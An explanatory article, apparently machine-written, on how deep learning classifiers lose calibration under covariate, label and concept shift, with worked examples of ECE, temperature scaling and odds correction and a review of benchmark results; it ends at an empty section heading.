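# Best practices for deploying deep learning models that must stay calibrated under distribution shift

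## What calibration is and how data can shift after deployment

A machine learning model is calibrated when the probabilities it gives match how often the predicted events happen. *Calibration through the Lens of Indistinguishability* (2025) uses a standard example from weather forecasting, in which it rains on 60% of the days that a calibrated predictor gives a 60% chance of rain. Deep learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, now supply such probabilities in medical diagnosis, driving and online advertising. Developers check calibration on the data they have, then deploy the model on data from other hospitals, other cameras or later years. Any difference between the two sets of data is a distribution shift. It can make the model miscalibrated even when its probabilities look the same as before.

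A classifier, the kind of model at issue here, sorts an input into one of several classes. The network computes a raw score for each class, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities: it raises the constant *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of them all. The class with the highest probability is the model's answer, and that probability is its confidence. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put the requirement in plain numbers: of 100 predictions with confidence 0.8, 80 should be right. In symbols, with Ŷ for the model's answer, Y for the true class and P̂ for the confidence:

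P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p, for every p from 0 to 1.

A model is overconfident if its average confidence is above its accuracy, and underconfident if it is below. The probability on the left-hand side depends on a distribution of cases, so calibration depends on both the model and the population. A network with unchanged weights can be calibrated in one hospital and overconfident in another.

This definition covers only the answer that the model chose. Lane (2025), in *A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics*, lists two stricter definitions, which require the probabilities to be right for each class separately or for all classes at once. These matter, for example, when a less likely diagnosis is the dangerous one. Most published work uses the looser definition.

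### Calibration, accuracy and ranking

Accuracy, the share of answers that are right, is a poor guide to calibration. *Calibration in Deep Learning* (Wang, 2023) compares two classifiers trained for the same two-class task with different loss functions. Their accuracies are 83.8% and 83.4%, and the slightly less accurate one is better calibrated. Guo and colleagues found a similar split between an old five-layer network and a newer 110-layer one on CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes. The newer network was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy, whereas the old network's confidence was close to its accuracy. Gains in accuracy don't always make calibration worse, though. Lane cites later work by Minderer and colleagues in which some of the more recent designs were among the best calibrated.

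A model can also be perfectly calibrated and useless. Suppose that 10% of a clinic's patients have a disease, and a model gives every patient a probability of 10% without using the X-ray. The model is calibrated because exactly 10% of the patients who get that probability have the disease. Simeone (2026), in *Decision Making Needs Uncertainty Quantification [Lecture Notes]*, shows that this holds for any problem: a predictor that always outputs the overall frequencies, or base rates, satisfies the definition of calibration just as the ideal predictor does. It lacks discrimination, or ranking, which means giving higher probabilities to the cases where the event is more likely. *Measures of predictive accuracy, miscalibration and discrimination* (2026) defines a predictor that does not discriminate as one that always predicts the base rate. Conversely, halving every probability from a calibrated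 model that ranks patients well would keep the patients in the same order but make the probabilities wrong.

A small calibration error can do less harm than a lack of information. In *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?*, Feng, Qian and Tang (2025) imagine a place where it rains on half of all days. One predictor always forecasts 50%. A second correctly forecasts 0% or 100% on 99 days in 100, and on the rest it forecasts 49% where the true rate is 51%, or the reverse. Only the first is perfectly calibrated, yet someone who acts on the second never has a lower expected payoff, whatever the decision. Feng and colleagues warn that an informative predictor doesn't always have this advantage, because the harm depends on where its errors fall. Suppose a bet wins 1 if it rains and loses 1,000 if it does not. Someone who trusted a forecast of 100% where the true rate is 99% would take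 the bet, at a heavy expected loss, while someone who trusted a constant forecast of 50% would decline it.

Calibration matters when a decision depends on the predicted probability itself. If missing a tumour is nine times as bad as a needless biopsy, a doctor should order the biopsy whenever the probability of a tumour exceeds 10%. Ranking patients by risk doesn't show which of them are above that threshold. Simeone proves that someone who has only calibrated probabilities to go on can do no better than to treat them as true and pick the action with the best expected result.

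### Scoring a set of predictions

Nobody can check calibration on a single case, since the answer is either right or wrong. The usual measure, expected calibration error (ECE), therefore groups predictions of similar confidence and compares each group's average confidence with its accuracy:

ECE = Σ (nₘ / n) × | accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ |

The sum runs over the groups, nₘ is the number of predictions in group m, and n is the total. Guo and colleagues used 15 groups of equal width. Take a simpler case, with 100 predictions at only two levels of confidence:

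| Confidence | Predictions | Right before a shift | Right after a shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 54 (90%) | 42 (70%) |
| 0.6 | 40 | 24 (60%) | 16 (40%) |

Before the shift, both gaps are zero, so ECE is 0. After the shift, it is 0.6 × |0.70 − 0.90| + 0.4 × |0.40 − 0.60| = 0.12 + 0.08 = 0.20. The model's confidences are the same in both columns, averaging 0.78, but accuracy has fallen from 78% to 58%.

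The signed gap, mean confidence minus accuracy, is +0.20 here, and the plus sign shows that the model is overconfident. However, the signed gap can hide errors that cancel. If 48 predictions in the first group and 30 in the second had been right, accuracy would again be 78% and the signed gap would be zero. ECE would still be 0.12, because the model would be overconfident in one group and underconfident in the other.

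ECE doesn't measure how informative predictions are, so the base-rate model scores a perfect 0. It is also a somewhat rough estimate, because its value depends on how the predictions are grouped. The Brier score and log loss reward both information and calibration, and lower is better for both. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the probabilities and the outcomes, where the class that occurred counts as 1 and every other class as 0. Log loss, also known as negative log-likelihood or cross-entropy, is the average negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Both are proper scoring rules, meaning that a model gets its best expected score by giving the true probabilities.

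Lane splits a proper scoring rule such as the Brier score into three parts: score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty. Reliability is the calibration error. Resolution is how much the outcomes differ between groups with different predictions. Uncertainty depends only on the data. Where an event happens half the time, a model that always gives 50% has a Brier score of 0.25, all of it from uncertainty. A calibrated model that gives 80% to half the cases and 20% to the rest has a resolution of 0.09, so it scores 0.16. ECE is 0 for both. A worse combined score after a shift does not show which part got worse, so it makes sense to report ECE and a proper scoring rule together. Calibration is also harder to achieve on more informative predictions, according to *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026).

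### Temperature scaling

Developers can recalibrate a miscalibrated trained model by adjusting its probabilities with a function fitted on held-out labelled data, called the calibration set. The most popular method is temperature scaling. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) traces the idea to a statistical test that Cox published in 1958. Guo and colleagues made temperature scaling standard for neural networks.

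The procedure does not change the network. A developer runs the network on the calibration set and finds the single positive number T, the temperature, that gives the lowest log loss when all the raw scores are divided by it. The system then divides every new set of scores by T before the softmax step. Suppose there are two classes, with raw scores of 2 and 0. At temperature 1 the first class gets a probability of e² / (e² + 1), or 0.88. At temperature 2 the scores become 1 and 0, and the same class gets 0.73. Higher temperatures move the probability towards 0.5, and temperatures below 1 move it towards 0 or 1. Dividing by a positive number keeps the scores in the same order, so the chosen class and the accuracy stay the same. Mattei and Loureiro prove that no other linear adjustment of the scores has this property.

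Temperature scaling fits only one number, the temperature T, yet in the experiments of Guo and colleagues it cut the ECE of the 110-layer network on CIFAR-100 from 16.5% to 1.3%. A far more flexible map, with a full matrix of fitted weights, raised the ECE to 25.5% because it had too many parameters for the calibration set. Fitting T is fast, and there is a single best value as long as the calibration set contains at least one mistake. If it contains none, usually because it is too small, the best-fitting temperature approaches zero and the model's confidence approaches 100% on every prediction. Mattei and Loureiro suggest preventing this by forbidding temperatures below 1.

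Temperature scaling makes the log loss implied by the model's own probabilities equal the log loss observed on the calibration set, but this equality need not hold on other data. Guo and colleagues explicitly assumed that the training, validation and test data came from the same distribution. With two classes, the model in the table above would get a temperature of exactly 1 before the shift, since it needs no correction there, and the whole gap of 0.20 would remain afterwards.

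### How the data can change

The joint distribution P(X, Y) describes a population of cases with inputs X and labels Y. It equals P(X) × P(Y|X), where P(X) is the distribution of inputs and P(Y|X) is the probability of each label given the input. It also equals P(Y) × P(X|Y), where P(Y) is the frequency of each label and P(X|Y) is the distribution of inputs among cases with that label. The model estimates P(Y|X). The common kinds of shift differ in which of these factors changes.

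In covariate shift, P(X) changes while P(Y|X) stays the same. For example, a hospital's new scanner may produce images with different contrast, while any given image still points to the same diagnosis. Both *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) and *Bias Assessment and Data Drift Detection in Medical Image Analysis* (2024) name scanners and imaging protocols as a common cause. However, *Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro, Walker and Glocker, 2019) reserves the equivalent of covariate shift for changes in the patients, such as their ages, and classifies scanner changes separately as "acquisition shift", because a scanner alters how anatomy turns into an image. The distinction matters in practice because a new scanner can also change P(Y|X). If it blurs small lesions, a clean-looking image may hide a tumour more often than before.

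Label shift is a change in P(Y) while P(X|Y) stays the same. For example, a disease may become rarer after a vaccination campaign, while patients who have it look the same on an X-ray as before. A given shadow on an X-ray is then less likely to mean disease, so the probabilities from a model trained before the campaign are too high.

Concept shift is a change in P(Y|X). For example, if a medical body lowers the blood pressure at which doctors diagnose hypertension, some patients' labels change from healthy to ill although their readings have not. Castro and colleagues describe a similar problem, in which hospitals label the same image using different grading scales. They see no clear solution without explicit assumptions about how the labelling changed, and expect that part of the data may need relabelling.

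Real cases seldom involve only one kind of shift. Castro and colleagues describe a model trained on brain scans of mostly older patients from a high-resolution research scanner and then used in clinics with weaker machines. The images differ, and so do the patients' ages and the frequencies of the tumour types. *Factorizable joint shift revisited* (2026) reports that critics have called covariate shift and label shift alone insufficient for common tasks. Factorizable joint shift is a proposed assumption that covers both. Covariate shift and label shift can also be hard to tell apart. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) points out that definitions of covariate shift usually leave open whether the class frequencies change too, and *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023) concludes that, under its assumptions, the data alone cannot separate the two.

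Evidence about which kind of shift has occurred has to come from knowledge of how the data arose. Castro and colleagues advise first asking whether the label causes the input or the input causes the label. A biopsy result reflects the disease that produced the skin lesion in the photograph, so a change in how common the disease is would be a plausible shift. A dermatologist's grade of "suspicious" comes from looking at the lesion, so a change in the patients or in how dermatologists grade is more plausible.

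Out-of-distribution inputs, which belong to none of the model's classes, are a separate problem. Snoek and Nado (2020), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a post on Google's research blog, give the example of a cat-and-dog classifier that receives an image of an airplane. Under the three kinds of shift above, the true label is still one of the model's classes, so one can compare the model's accuracy with its confidence. Every answer the model can give for the airplane is wrong, so the most one can ask is that it spread its probability evenly, because low confidence gives a warning. Some papers also call shifted inputs "out-of-distribution", which blurs a difference that matters for any test of calibration.

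### Three recommendations from 2020

The blog post summarised a benchmark by Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019), in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a team at Google and DeepMind that compared methods for estimating uncertainty on image, text and advertising data, and found that accuracy and calibration both tended to worsen as the shift grew. Snoek and Nado, who were among its authors, drew three recommendations for practitioners:

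1. Uncertainty under shift is "a real concern that needs to be considered when training models".
2. Progress on in-distribution test data, whether in accuracy or in calibration, "often does not translate to improved calibration on shifted data".
3. Deep ensembles were "the most robust to dataset shift" of all the methods considered, and about five networks are enough. A deep ensemble consists of several networks, each trained separately from its own random starting point, and its output is the average of their predicted probabilities.

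The first raises a concern but doesn't include what a team should do about it. The second includes the word "often", which allows for cases where gains do carry over, and the third applies only to the methods in a 2019 comparison. The following sections test each against later evidence.

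## Why calibration measured on the test set can fail in use

Calibration is always defined for a particular population. This is partly why, as Snoek and Nado warn, good calibration on in-distribution data often fails to carry over to shifted data. *The Calibration Generalization Gap* (Carrell, Mallinar and colleagues, 2022) makes the dependence on the population explicit by writing ECE with the distribution as a subscript. Whether a test result holds for another distribution depends on what has changed.

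### A change in the mix of inputs

Take a model with two classes, positive and negative. Its output f(x) is the probability it gives to the positive class for an input x. The true rate r(x) is the actual chance that such an input is positive. Many different inputs get the same output, and among those that get the output s, the share of positives is a weighted average of their true rates:

P(Y = 1 | f(X) = s) = Σ P(x | f(X) = s) × r(x)

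The sum is over all inputs with f(x) = s, and each input's true rate is weighted by how common that input is among them. Calibration requires this weighted average to equal s, but the individual true rates can differ from s.

Suppose a pneumonia model outputs 0.8 for some X-rays of adults, 60% of whom have pneumonia, and for some X-rays of children, all of whom have it. In the test set, half of the X-rays with an output of 0.8 come from adults. The share of positives is 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.8, so the model is calibrated at that output. At a new hospital, adults make up 90% of these cases, and the share is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 1.0 = 0.64. The model is now overconfident by 16 percentage points, even though every X-ray has the same output and the same true rate of pneumonia as before (pure covariate shift). At a children's hospital with the opposite mix, the share would be 0.96 and the model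 would be underconfident.

Covariate shift doesn't always change a model's calibration. Dong, Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Expectation Consistency Loss*, prove that the share of positives at each output stays the same if and only if the average true rate among the inputs with that output stays the same. The distribution of inputs can otherwise change in any way. In their example, the input is a single number, and both the model's output and the true rate depend only on its distance from zero. Moving the average input from −0.5 to +0.5 changes which inputs are common, but inputs of −1 and +1 both have an output of 0.75 and a true rate of 0.5, so the output of 0.75 is too high by 0.25 both before and after the shift.

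A model that outputs the true rate for every input stays calibrated under any change in the mix of inputs. All inputs with an output of 0.8 have a true rate of 0.8, so their average is 0.8 however they are weighted. Some papers, including *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (Zhang, Batista and Kanhere, 2026), use the word "calibrated" for this property. It is much stronger than ordinary calibration, which only requires each output to equal the average true rate of the inputs that receive it. *Beyond calibration* (Perez-Lebel, Le Morvan and Varoquaux, 2022) lists confusing the two as a common source of error.

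Perez-Lebel and colleagues also looked for such hidden variation in 15 image classifiers. They took images that a network classified with similar confidence, split them into regions according to the network's internal features, and compared accuracy between the regions on images they had not used to choose the split. On ImageNet-R, which contains 30,000 images of paintings, toys, tattoos and other renditions of familiar objects, accuracy differed substantially between regions for most networks. After recalibration, one network was calibrated on average but strongly overconfident in one region and underconfident in another. Recalibration can't remove this variation, because it gives the same new probability to all inputs that shared the old one.

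On ordinary photographs like the training data, the same test found little or no variation. This doesn't show that the pneumonia example is unusual, because the method gives only a lower bound, and a rare group barely affects it. Suppose 99% of the inputs with an output of 0.8 have a true rate of 0.8, and the other 1% have a true rate of 0.5. The overall share of positives is 0.797, which is too close to 0.8 to distinguish with a test set of normal size. If the rare inputs make up 90% of these inputs in use, the share falls to 0.53.

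### A change in the class frequencies

Label shift changes the true rate of nearly every input, so even a model that output the true rates before the shift becomes miscalibrated. The correction follows from Bayes' rule, which is easiest to use with odds. A probability p corresponds to odds of p / (1 − p). The odds that an input is positive equal the prior odds, which depend only on the class frequencies, times a likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the input is among positives than among negatives. Label shift leaves the likelihood ratio unchanged, so:

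new odds = old odds × (new prior odds / old prior odds)

If the positive class falls from 50% of cases to 10%, the prior odds fall from 1 to 1/9, and all the odds shrink by a factor of nine:

| Correct probability before | Odds before | Odds after | Correct probability after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 1 | 1/9 | 0.10 |
| 0.80 | 4 | 4/9 | 0.31 |
| 0.90 | 9 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 0.99 | 99 | 11 | 0.92 |

With more than two classes, one multiplies each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then divides each product by the sum of the products so that the results add up to 1.

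*Distribution-free uncertainty quantification for classification under label shift* (Podkopaev and Ramdas, 2021) proves that the rule also holds for groups of inputs with similar outputs, so the model doesn't have to output each input's true rate. If the inputs within each class are distributed as before, the model's outputs within each class are too, and Bayes' rule applies to the outputs directly. A model that was calibrated before the shift is therefore calibrated again after the correction, provided that the new class frequencies are known. Estimating them is a separate problem, which belongs with recalibration on data from the deployment setting.

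Ranking measures don't detect label shift. The most common one is the area under the curve (AUC), the chance that a random positive case gets a higher output than a random negative one. Tasche (2025), in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, notes that neither label shift nor the correction for it changes AUC. Lenders commonly use the odds rule to adjust estimated probabilities of default. Tasche's main warning to them is that a new overall frequency does not determine the right correction by itself, because the correction also depends on the type of shift.

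For example, suppose a model correctly predicts a probability of 0.8 for half of its cases and 0.2 for the other half, so 50% of cases are positive. If the 0.2 group grows to 90% of cases and the true rate in each group stays the same, the overall positive rate falls to 26%, but every prediction is still correct. Someone who saw only this fall and assumed label shift would apply the odds rule and lower the correct 0.8 to 0.58.

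### Why one temperature cannot correct every shift

Temperature scaling of a two-class model divides the log odds by T. Correcting for label shift instead requires adding a constant to the log odds, because multiplying the odds by 1/9 is the same as adding log(1/9), or about −2.2. A probability of 0.5 has log odds of zero, so temperature scaling leaves it at 0.5, while the example in the table requires 0.10. Temperature scaling also can't turn 0.8 into 0.31, because it never changes which class the model predicts.

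The remedy for a change in class frequencies is to fit a constant, called a bias term, for each class along with the temperature. Godau, Kalinowski and colleagues tested this on 30 medical image tasks in *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023). They calibrated a network for each task, then built test sets in which the most common class was up to ten times as frequent as the rarest. Calibration error generally grew with the imbalance, and temperature scaling did not prevent this. Fitting bias terms, with the calibration cases weighted to match the new class frequencies, kept the error close to zero at every level of imbalance. On the tasks with two classes, it also cut the rate of wrong decisions by an average of 25% compared with no recalibration. Of 53 earlier papers that used the same data, they found only one that explicitly mentioned recalibration.

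Bias terms don't solve the problem of a changed input mix. In the pneumonia example, 0.8 should become 0.64, which requires a temperature of about 2.4. That temperature would also turn 0.9 into 0.71, although the cases with an output of 0.9 may have kept the same mix and need no correction. The correction at each output depends on which inputs share it, and these corrections need not lie on a curve that one or two fitted numbers can describe.

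A temperature that is right for the source data can adjust confidence in the wrong direction on new data. *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?* (2026) fitted temperatures for two networks on CheXpert, a collection of chest X-rays, and applied them to MIMIC-CXR, a different collection. The networks were underconfident on CheXpert, so the fitted temperatures were below 1, between 0.75 and 0.82. On MIMIC-CXR, these temperatures did not consistently improve ECE, and confidence in wrong predictions rose. The rise alone does not prove that calibration got worse, because any temperature below 1 raises confidence in right and wrong answers alike. But it adds to the harm from errors when the networks make more of them than they did on the source data.

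### A change in what the labels mean

Concept shift can make any of a model's outputs wrong without changing the distribution of its inputs or outputs. Suppose a model outputs 0.25 for half of its cases and 0.75 for the other half, and both match the true rates of positive cases. A new labelling rule then swaps those rates, so that 75% of the cases with an output of 0.25 are positive, and 25% of the cases with an output of 0.75 are positive. Every output is now wrong by 0.5, but the distribution of inputs, the average output of 0.5 and the overall positive rate of 50% are unchanged.

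*When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (Afrin and Shihab, 2026) states the general result in a study of language models that grade answers. It describes calibration as local to a distribution and gives a proposition in which two target populations have identical distributions of outputs and the same overall share of correct answers, but the same calibrated model has a calibration error of 0 on one and 1/2 on the other. Summary figures like these therefore can't show that a model is still calibrated. Showing that requires labels from the target population or an assumption that rules out concept shift.

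### Why confidence stays high on degraded inputs

The arguments so far allow errors in both directions, but networks tend to become overconfident when images are blurred, noisy or dark. Degraded images contain less evidence, so the true probabilities move towards the base rates, and a calibrated model's confidence would have to fall with them. In a two-class network, confidence depends only on the difference between the two raw scores. A difference of 4 on a clear image gives a confidence of 0.98. If fog makes such images so ambiguous that the network is right only 60% of the time, the difference would have to shrink to about 0.4 for confidence to match. If the fog weakens the network's internal features but the difference falls only to 3, confidence is still 0.95.

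The way a network calculates its raw scores does not by itself link their size to the amount of evidence in the image. Training creates this link by penalising confident wrong answers, but only for the kinds of images in the training data. A network trained without foggy images has had no training signal to shrink its raw scores by the right amount in fog.

Carrell and colleagues found a related pattern on clean images. They trained a network to tell cars from trucks, repeatedly using the same 10,000 synthetic images. Early in training, its ECE on new images was below 0.05, even though it got more than 20% of them wrong. As it came to fit the training images almost perfectly, its confidence rose to match its accuracy on those images and was just as high on new ones. By the end, most predictions were in the highest confidence group, and ECE was close to the error rate. This is expected when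 a model is nearly certain of everything, because the gap between its confidence and its accuracy is then about equal to its error rate. Networks that trained on fresh images throughout kept a low ECE.

Those experiments used new images from the same distribution as the training data. Degraded images may have a similar effect, with raw scores staying close to their usual size while accuracy falls. One could test this hypothesis by recording the difference between the two highest raw scores as blur increases. The network could instead become underconfident if blur shrinks the raw scores faster than it removes evidence.

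The tendency toward overconfidence follows partly from arithmetic. A network with an average confidence of 0.99 can be underconfident by at most 0.01, so almost any substantial miscalibration has to be overconfidence. Arithmetic also limits underconfidence on images so degraded that they contain no information about the label. If there are K equally common classes, the network is right on 1/K of these images on average, whatever it answers. Its confidence is the largest of K probabilities that sum to 1, so it is at least 1/K, and the network cannot be underconfident on these images on average.

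The averaging formula and the odds rule are also mathematically proved under their assumptions, but whether a particular hospital's data satisfy covariate shift or label shift is an empirical question.

### Whether a more accurate model escapes the problem

The arguments above also apply to highly accurate models, unless high accuracy removes a premise those arguments rely on. Carrell and colleagues found that networks with a small gap between training error and test error had a small calibration error. This offers some support for the idea that a sufficiently accurate model would stay calibrated, but the result covers only data from the training distribution.

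Covariate shift can break calibration when inputs with the same output have different true rates, and high accuracy doesn't rule this out. Accuracy depends only on which side of 0.5 an output falls, so even a model with the best possible accuracy can give the same output to inputs whose true rates vary widely on that side. In the pneumonia example, both groups have true rates above 0.5, so "pneumonia" is the best possible answer for every patient with an output of 0.8, but the output is still wrong when the mix of groups changes. Perez-Lebel and colleagues construct a similar case, a calibrated classifier with the best possible accuracy whose outputs differ from the true rate on every input.

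High accuracy limits the damage from a mild covariate shift. If no input becomes more than w times as common as in the test set, the error rate can grow by at most a factor of w, so a model with 1% errors has at most 5% errors when w is 5. But rare inputs can become much more common. Suppose a model gives every case a confidence of 0.99 and misclassifies only one kind of image, which makes up 1% of the test set and which it always gets wrong. The model is 99% accurate and calibrated on the test set. If those images grow to 20% of cases in use, accuracy drops to 80% while confidence stays at 0.99.

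Under label shift, even the best possible model needs correcting for the new class frequencies if some inputs could belong to either class. Podkopaev and Ramdas show this by simulating two overlapping classes, equally common in the source data, and using the exact formula for the true probabilities as the model. When the positive class grew to 80% of cases, the prior odds rose from 1 to 4, so inputs that the model had correctly scored at 0.5 were now positive 80% of the time. The correction would make no difference only if every input had a true rate of 0 or 1. That isn't the case in many practical problems, because two patients with identical X-rays, for example, can have different diagnoses.

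Under concept shift, the accuracy measured on the test set is out of date because the test labels predate the change. For example, if a hospital adopts a new grading scale, a model that reproduces the old scale perfectly and with near-certain confidence would be wrong on every image the new scale grades differently.

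## What experiments found when calibrated models met shifted data

The averaging formula and the odds rule explain how a shift can break calibration, but not how much calibration a working network is likely to lose. Four benchmarks published between 2019 and 2026 measured this loss, and their results differ on whether good calibration on in-distribution data predicts good calibration under shift. They differ partly because they tested different things: whether a model's calibration error stays low, whether a correction fitted on clean data still helps, or whether the best calibrated of several models remains the best after the shift.

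### How much calibration error grows

The 2019 benchmark behind Google's recommendations compared methods for estimating uncertainty, mostly using one network design per dataset. For images, Ovadia and colleagues trained a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in 10 classes, and a 50-layer network on ImageNet, a much larger set in 1,000 classes. They then distorted the test images in 16 ways, such as Gaussian blur, at five strengths each. This produced 80 distorted versions of each test set, all with the same true labels as the original.

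Accuracy and ECE got worse for every method as the distortions got stronger. The methods had similarly low ECE at low strengths but differed widely at high strengths, where ensembles did best, so a comparison on clean images would have given little reason to prefer any one method. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than the originals at medium and high strengths.

The text experiment in the same benchmark is weaker evidence about calibration. The network learned to sort newsgroup posts into ten topics, and the "shifted" posts came from ten other topics, so none of its answers for those posts could be right. The experiment can therefore test whether confidence falls on out-of-distribution text, but not whether confidence matches accuracy. With temperature scaling, confidence hardly fell.

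Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, ran a similar test on recent networks for satellite and aerial images. They took 16 encoders, which are networks that turn an image into a list of numerical features. Eight had learned from satellite or aerial images, seven had learned from everyday photographs, and one used random filters instead of learned ones. The team kept every encoder frozen, meaning that its weights did not change, and trained a single linear layer on top of it for each of four classification datasets. They then added simulated cloud, sensor noise or motion blur to the test images, at five strengths. Average accuracy over the 16 encoders fell steeply:

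| Simulated degradation | Clean images | Strength 3 | Strength 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud and shadow | 0.84 | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Motion blur | 0.84 | 0.66 | 0.47 |
| Sensor noise | 0.84 | 0.15 | 0.08 |

Confidence fell much less than accuracy. On clean images, average ECE was 0.034 for the satellite encoders and 0.038 for those trained on photographs. At cloud strength 3, all but one of the 16 encoders had an ECE above 0.2, and at strength 5, ECE ranged from 0.32 to 0.82. Almost every encoder was overconfident, and the gap between confidence and accuracy grew with the strength of the degradation.

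Lehmann and colleagues also found some support for the idea that a network stays confident on degraded images because its internal features barely change. They used a similarity measure that equals 1 when a set of images keeps the same arrangement in feature space after degradation. It averaged about 0.82 for the satellite encoders and 0.61 for the photograph encoders. The satellite encoders were also more overconfident, with an average ECE of 0.400 at cloud strength 3, against 0.241 for the photograph encoders. The link is only a correlation, and one satellite encoder, Panopticon, is a clear exception. Its features hardly changed, yet it made the fewest confident errors on strongly altered images.

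These degradations are synthetic, and some are extreme. At strength 5, cloud covers the whole image, and a calibrated model would have to predict something close to the base rates. Lehmann and colleagues cite another benchmark, EarthShift, in which real changes of region, sensor and date reduced the performance of satellite models by roughly 15 to 20%. Cloud at strength 3 reduced accuracy by 60%. The ECE values above are therefore a poor guide to how large ECE would be after an ordinary change of region or sensor.

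Real shifts can still make calibration substantially worse. *How well do frozen foundation models transfer?* tested three classifiers that look for diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. After temperature scaling, their ECE was between 0.014 and 0.022 on the development data and between 0.086 and 0.149 on an external dataset.

### How a shift can lower calibration error

Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, report that ECE fell for three newer image classifiers as distortion increased, although their accuracy fell too. They tested these newer designs (ConvNeXt, EVA and BEiT) and three older ones (ResNet, ViT and Swin Transformer) on ImageNet, with 19 types of image distortion at five strengths. For the older designs, ECE rose with the strength of the distortion, as in the 2019 benchmark.

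The newer networks were underconfident on clean images, and that explains the result. A shift changes the signed gap by the difference between two falls:

signed gap after = signed gap before + (fall in accuracy − fall in confidence)

The term in brackets is the drift. It is positive when accuracy falls faster than confidence, which is the usual effect of degraded images. If the signed gap starts below zero, a positive drift first moves it towards zero and only later makes the model overconfident. Suppose a classifier starts out underconfident by 0.09, and a developer recalibrates a copy of it on clean data. For simplicity, let recalibration raise average confidence by 0.09 everywhere:

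| Distortion | Accuracy | Original confidence | Original signed gap | Recalibrated confidence | Recalibrated signed gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 | 0.76 | −0.09 | 0.85 | 0.00 |
| Mild | 0.75 | 0.70 | −0.05 | 0.79 | +0.04 |
| Strong | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.00 | 0.67 | +0.09 |
| Severe | 0.40 | 0.45 | +0.05 | 0.54 | +0.14 |

Under strong distortion, the original model has a signed gap of zero, but its error rate has risen from 15% to 42%. Someone who tracked only calibration would think the model had improved.

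Hekler and colleagues measured a fall in ECE itself, so the newer models' probabilities matched their accuracy better on distorted images than on clean ones, at least on average within the groups. A signed gap of zero alone would not have shown this, because it can hide errors that cancel. But the match depends on the strength of the distortion. Nothing in the model stops the drift when the gap reaches zero, and a slightly stronger shift leaves the model overconfident.

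Another result from the satellite benchmark may have the same cause. Lehmann and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a Gaussian process, which keeps a range of possible functions instead of choosing one. This roughly halved ECE under severe cloud but raised it on clean images from about 0.036 to 0.108. The change may have lowered the model's confidence on all images, making it underconfident on clean ones. If so, ECE fell under cloud even though the model was no better at recognising degraded images.

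ECE can also be low under shift because the model's predictions have become uninformative. In the retinopathy benchmark, RETFound had the lowest ECE of the three models on external data, 0.086. It gave many images a probability near 0.5 and was right about half the time on them, so these predictions were well calibrated but of little help to a doctor. Its Brier score was 0.185, clearly worse than MedSigLIP's 0.127.

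### When a correction fitted on clean data helps

By the same arithmetic, recalibrating on clean data makes the average gap after the shift worse when the drift d is more than half of u, the model's underconfidence on clean data. The original model is then off by |d − u| on average, while a model whose recalibration removed exactly u is off by d. In the example above, the threshold is a drift of 0.045, just beyond the mild distortion.

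On clean ImageNet images, Hekler and colleagues cut the ECE of ConvNeXt from 0.094 to 0.016 by recalibrating it. If the whole 0.094 was underconfidence, recalibration would start to increase the error once accuracy had fallen about 5 percentage points more than confidence. Recalibration did worsen calibration under strong distortion, raising the ECE of EVA by 0.034 at the highest strength.

EVA also got worse on ImageNet-V2, a set of 10,000 newer photographs collected by following the original ImageNet procedure. This shift is mild and natural, so the problem isn't limited to artificial damage. Even after a harmful recalibration, the newer models had a lower ECE than the older ones on ImageNet-V2 and on ImageNet-A, a collection of difficult photographs. The ImageNet-A comparison is unfair to ResNet-50, one of the older models tested, because the images in that set were chosen because ResNet-50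 gets them wrong.

A model that starts out overconfident is in a better position. If it is overconfident by o on clean data, it is off by o + d after the shift, and removing o helps however large the drift is. The remaining error, d, still grows with the shift. This fits what Ovadia and colleagues saw on images, where temperature scaling clearly improved on the unmodified network but ECE still rose sharply as the distortion got stronger. It may also explain why, in *Breast Ultrasound AI Under Dataset Shift*, temperature scaling lowered ECE and log loss on both internal and external images, with larger gains on the external ones.

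On shifted advertising data, a network with temperature scaling had a worse Brier score than the same network without recalibration. Ovadia and colleagues trained the network on 37 million examples, each with 13 numerical and 26 categorical features, to predict whether a user would click on an advert. They created the shift by replacing categorical values with random ones, which roughly imitates categories that appear and disappear over time. A higher probability of replacement made the shift stronger.

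When temperature scaling worsens the Brier score in a task with two classes, the whole loss comes from calibration. Scaling maps different probabilities to different probabilities, so cases share a prediction afterwards only if they shared one before. The predictions therefore stay as informative as they were, and two of the three parts of the Brier score, resolution and uncertainty, don't change. The arithmetic above would produce such a loss if the network was underconfident on its clean validation data.

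In the satellite benchmark, temperature scaling made almost no difference. Lehmann and colleagues fitted the temperature on 400 clean images per dataset. At cloud strength 3, average ECE went from 0.400 to 0.403 for the satellite encoders and from 0.241 to 0.251 for the photograph encoders. The models were already close to calibrated on clean images, so the fitted temperatures had little to correct, and the clean images contained no information about the overconfidence that cloud would cause. On the retinopathy benchmark's real external data, temperature scaling barely reduced ECE, and for RETFound it slightly increased it.

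### Whether the best-calibrated model stays the best

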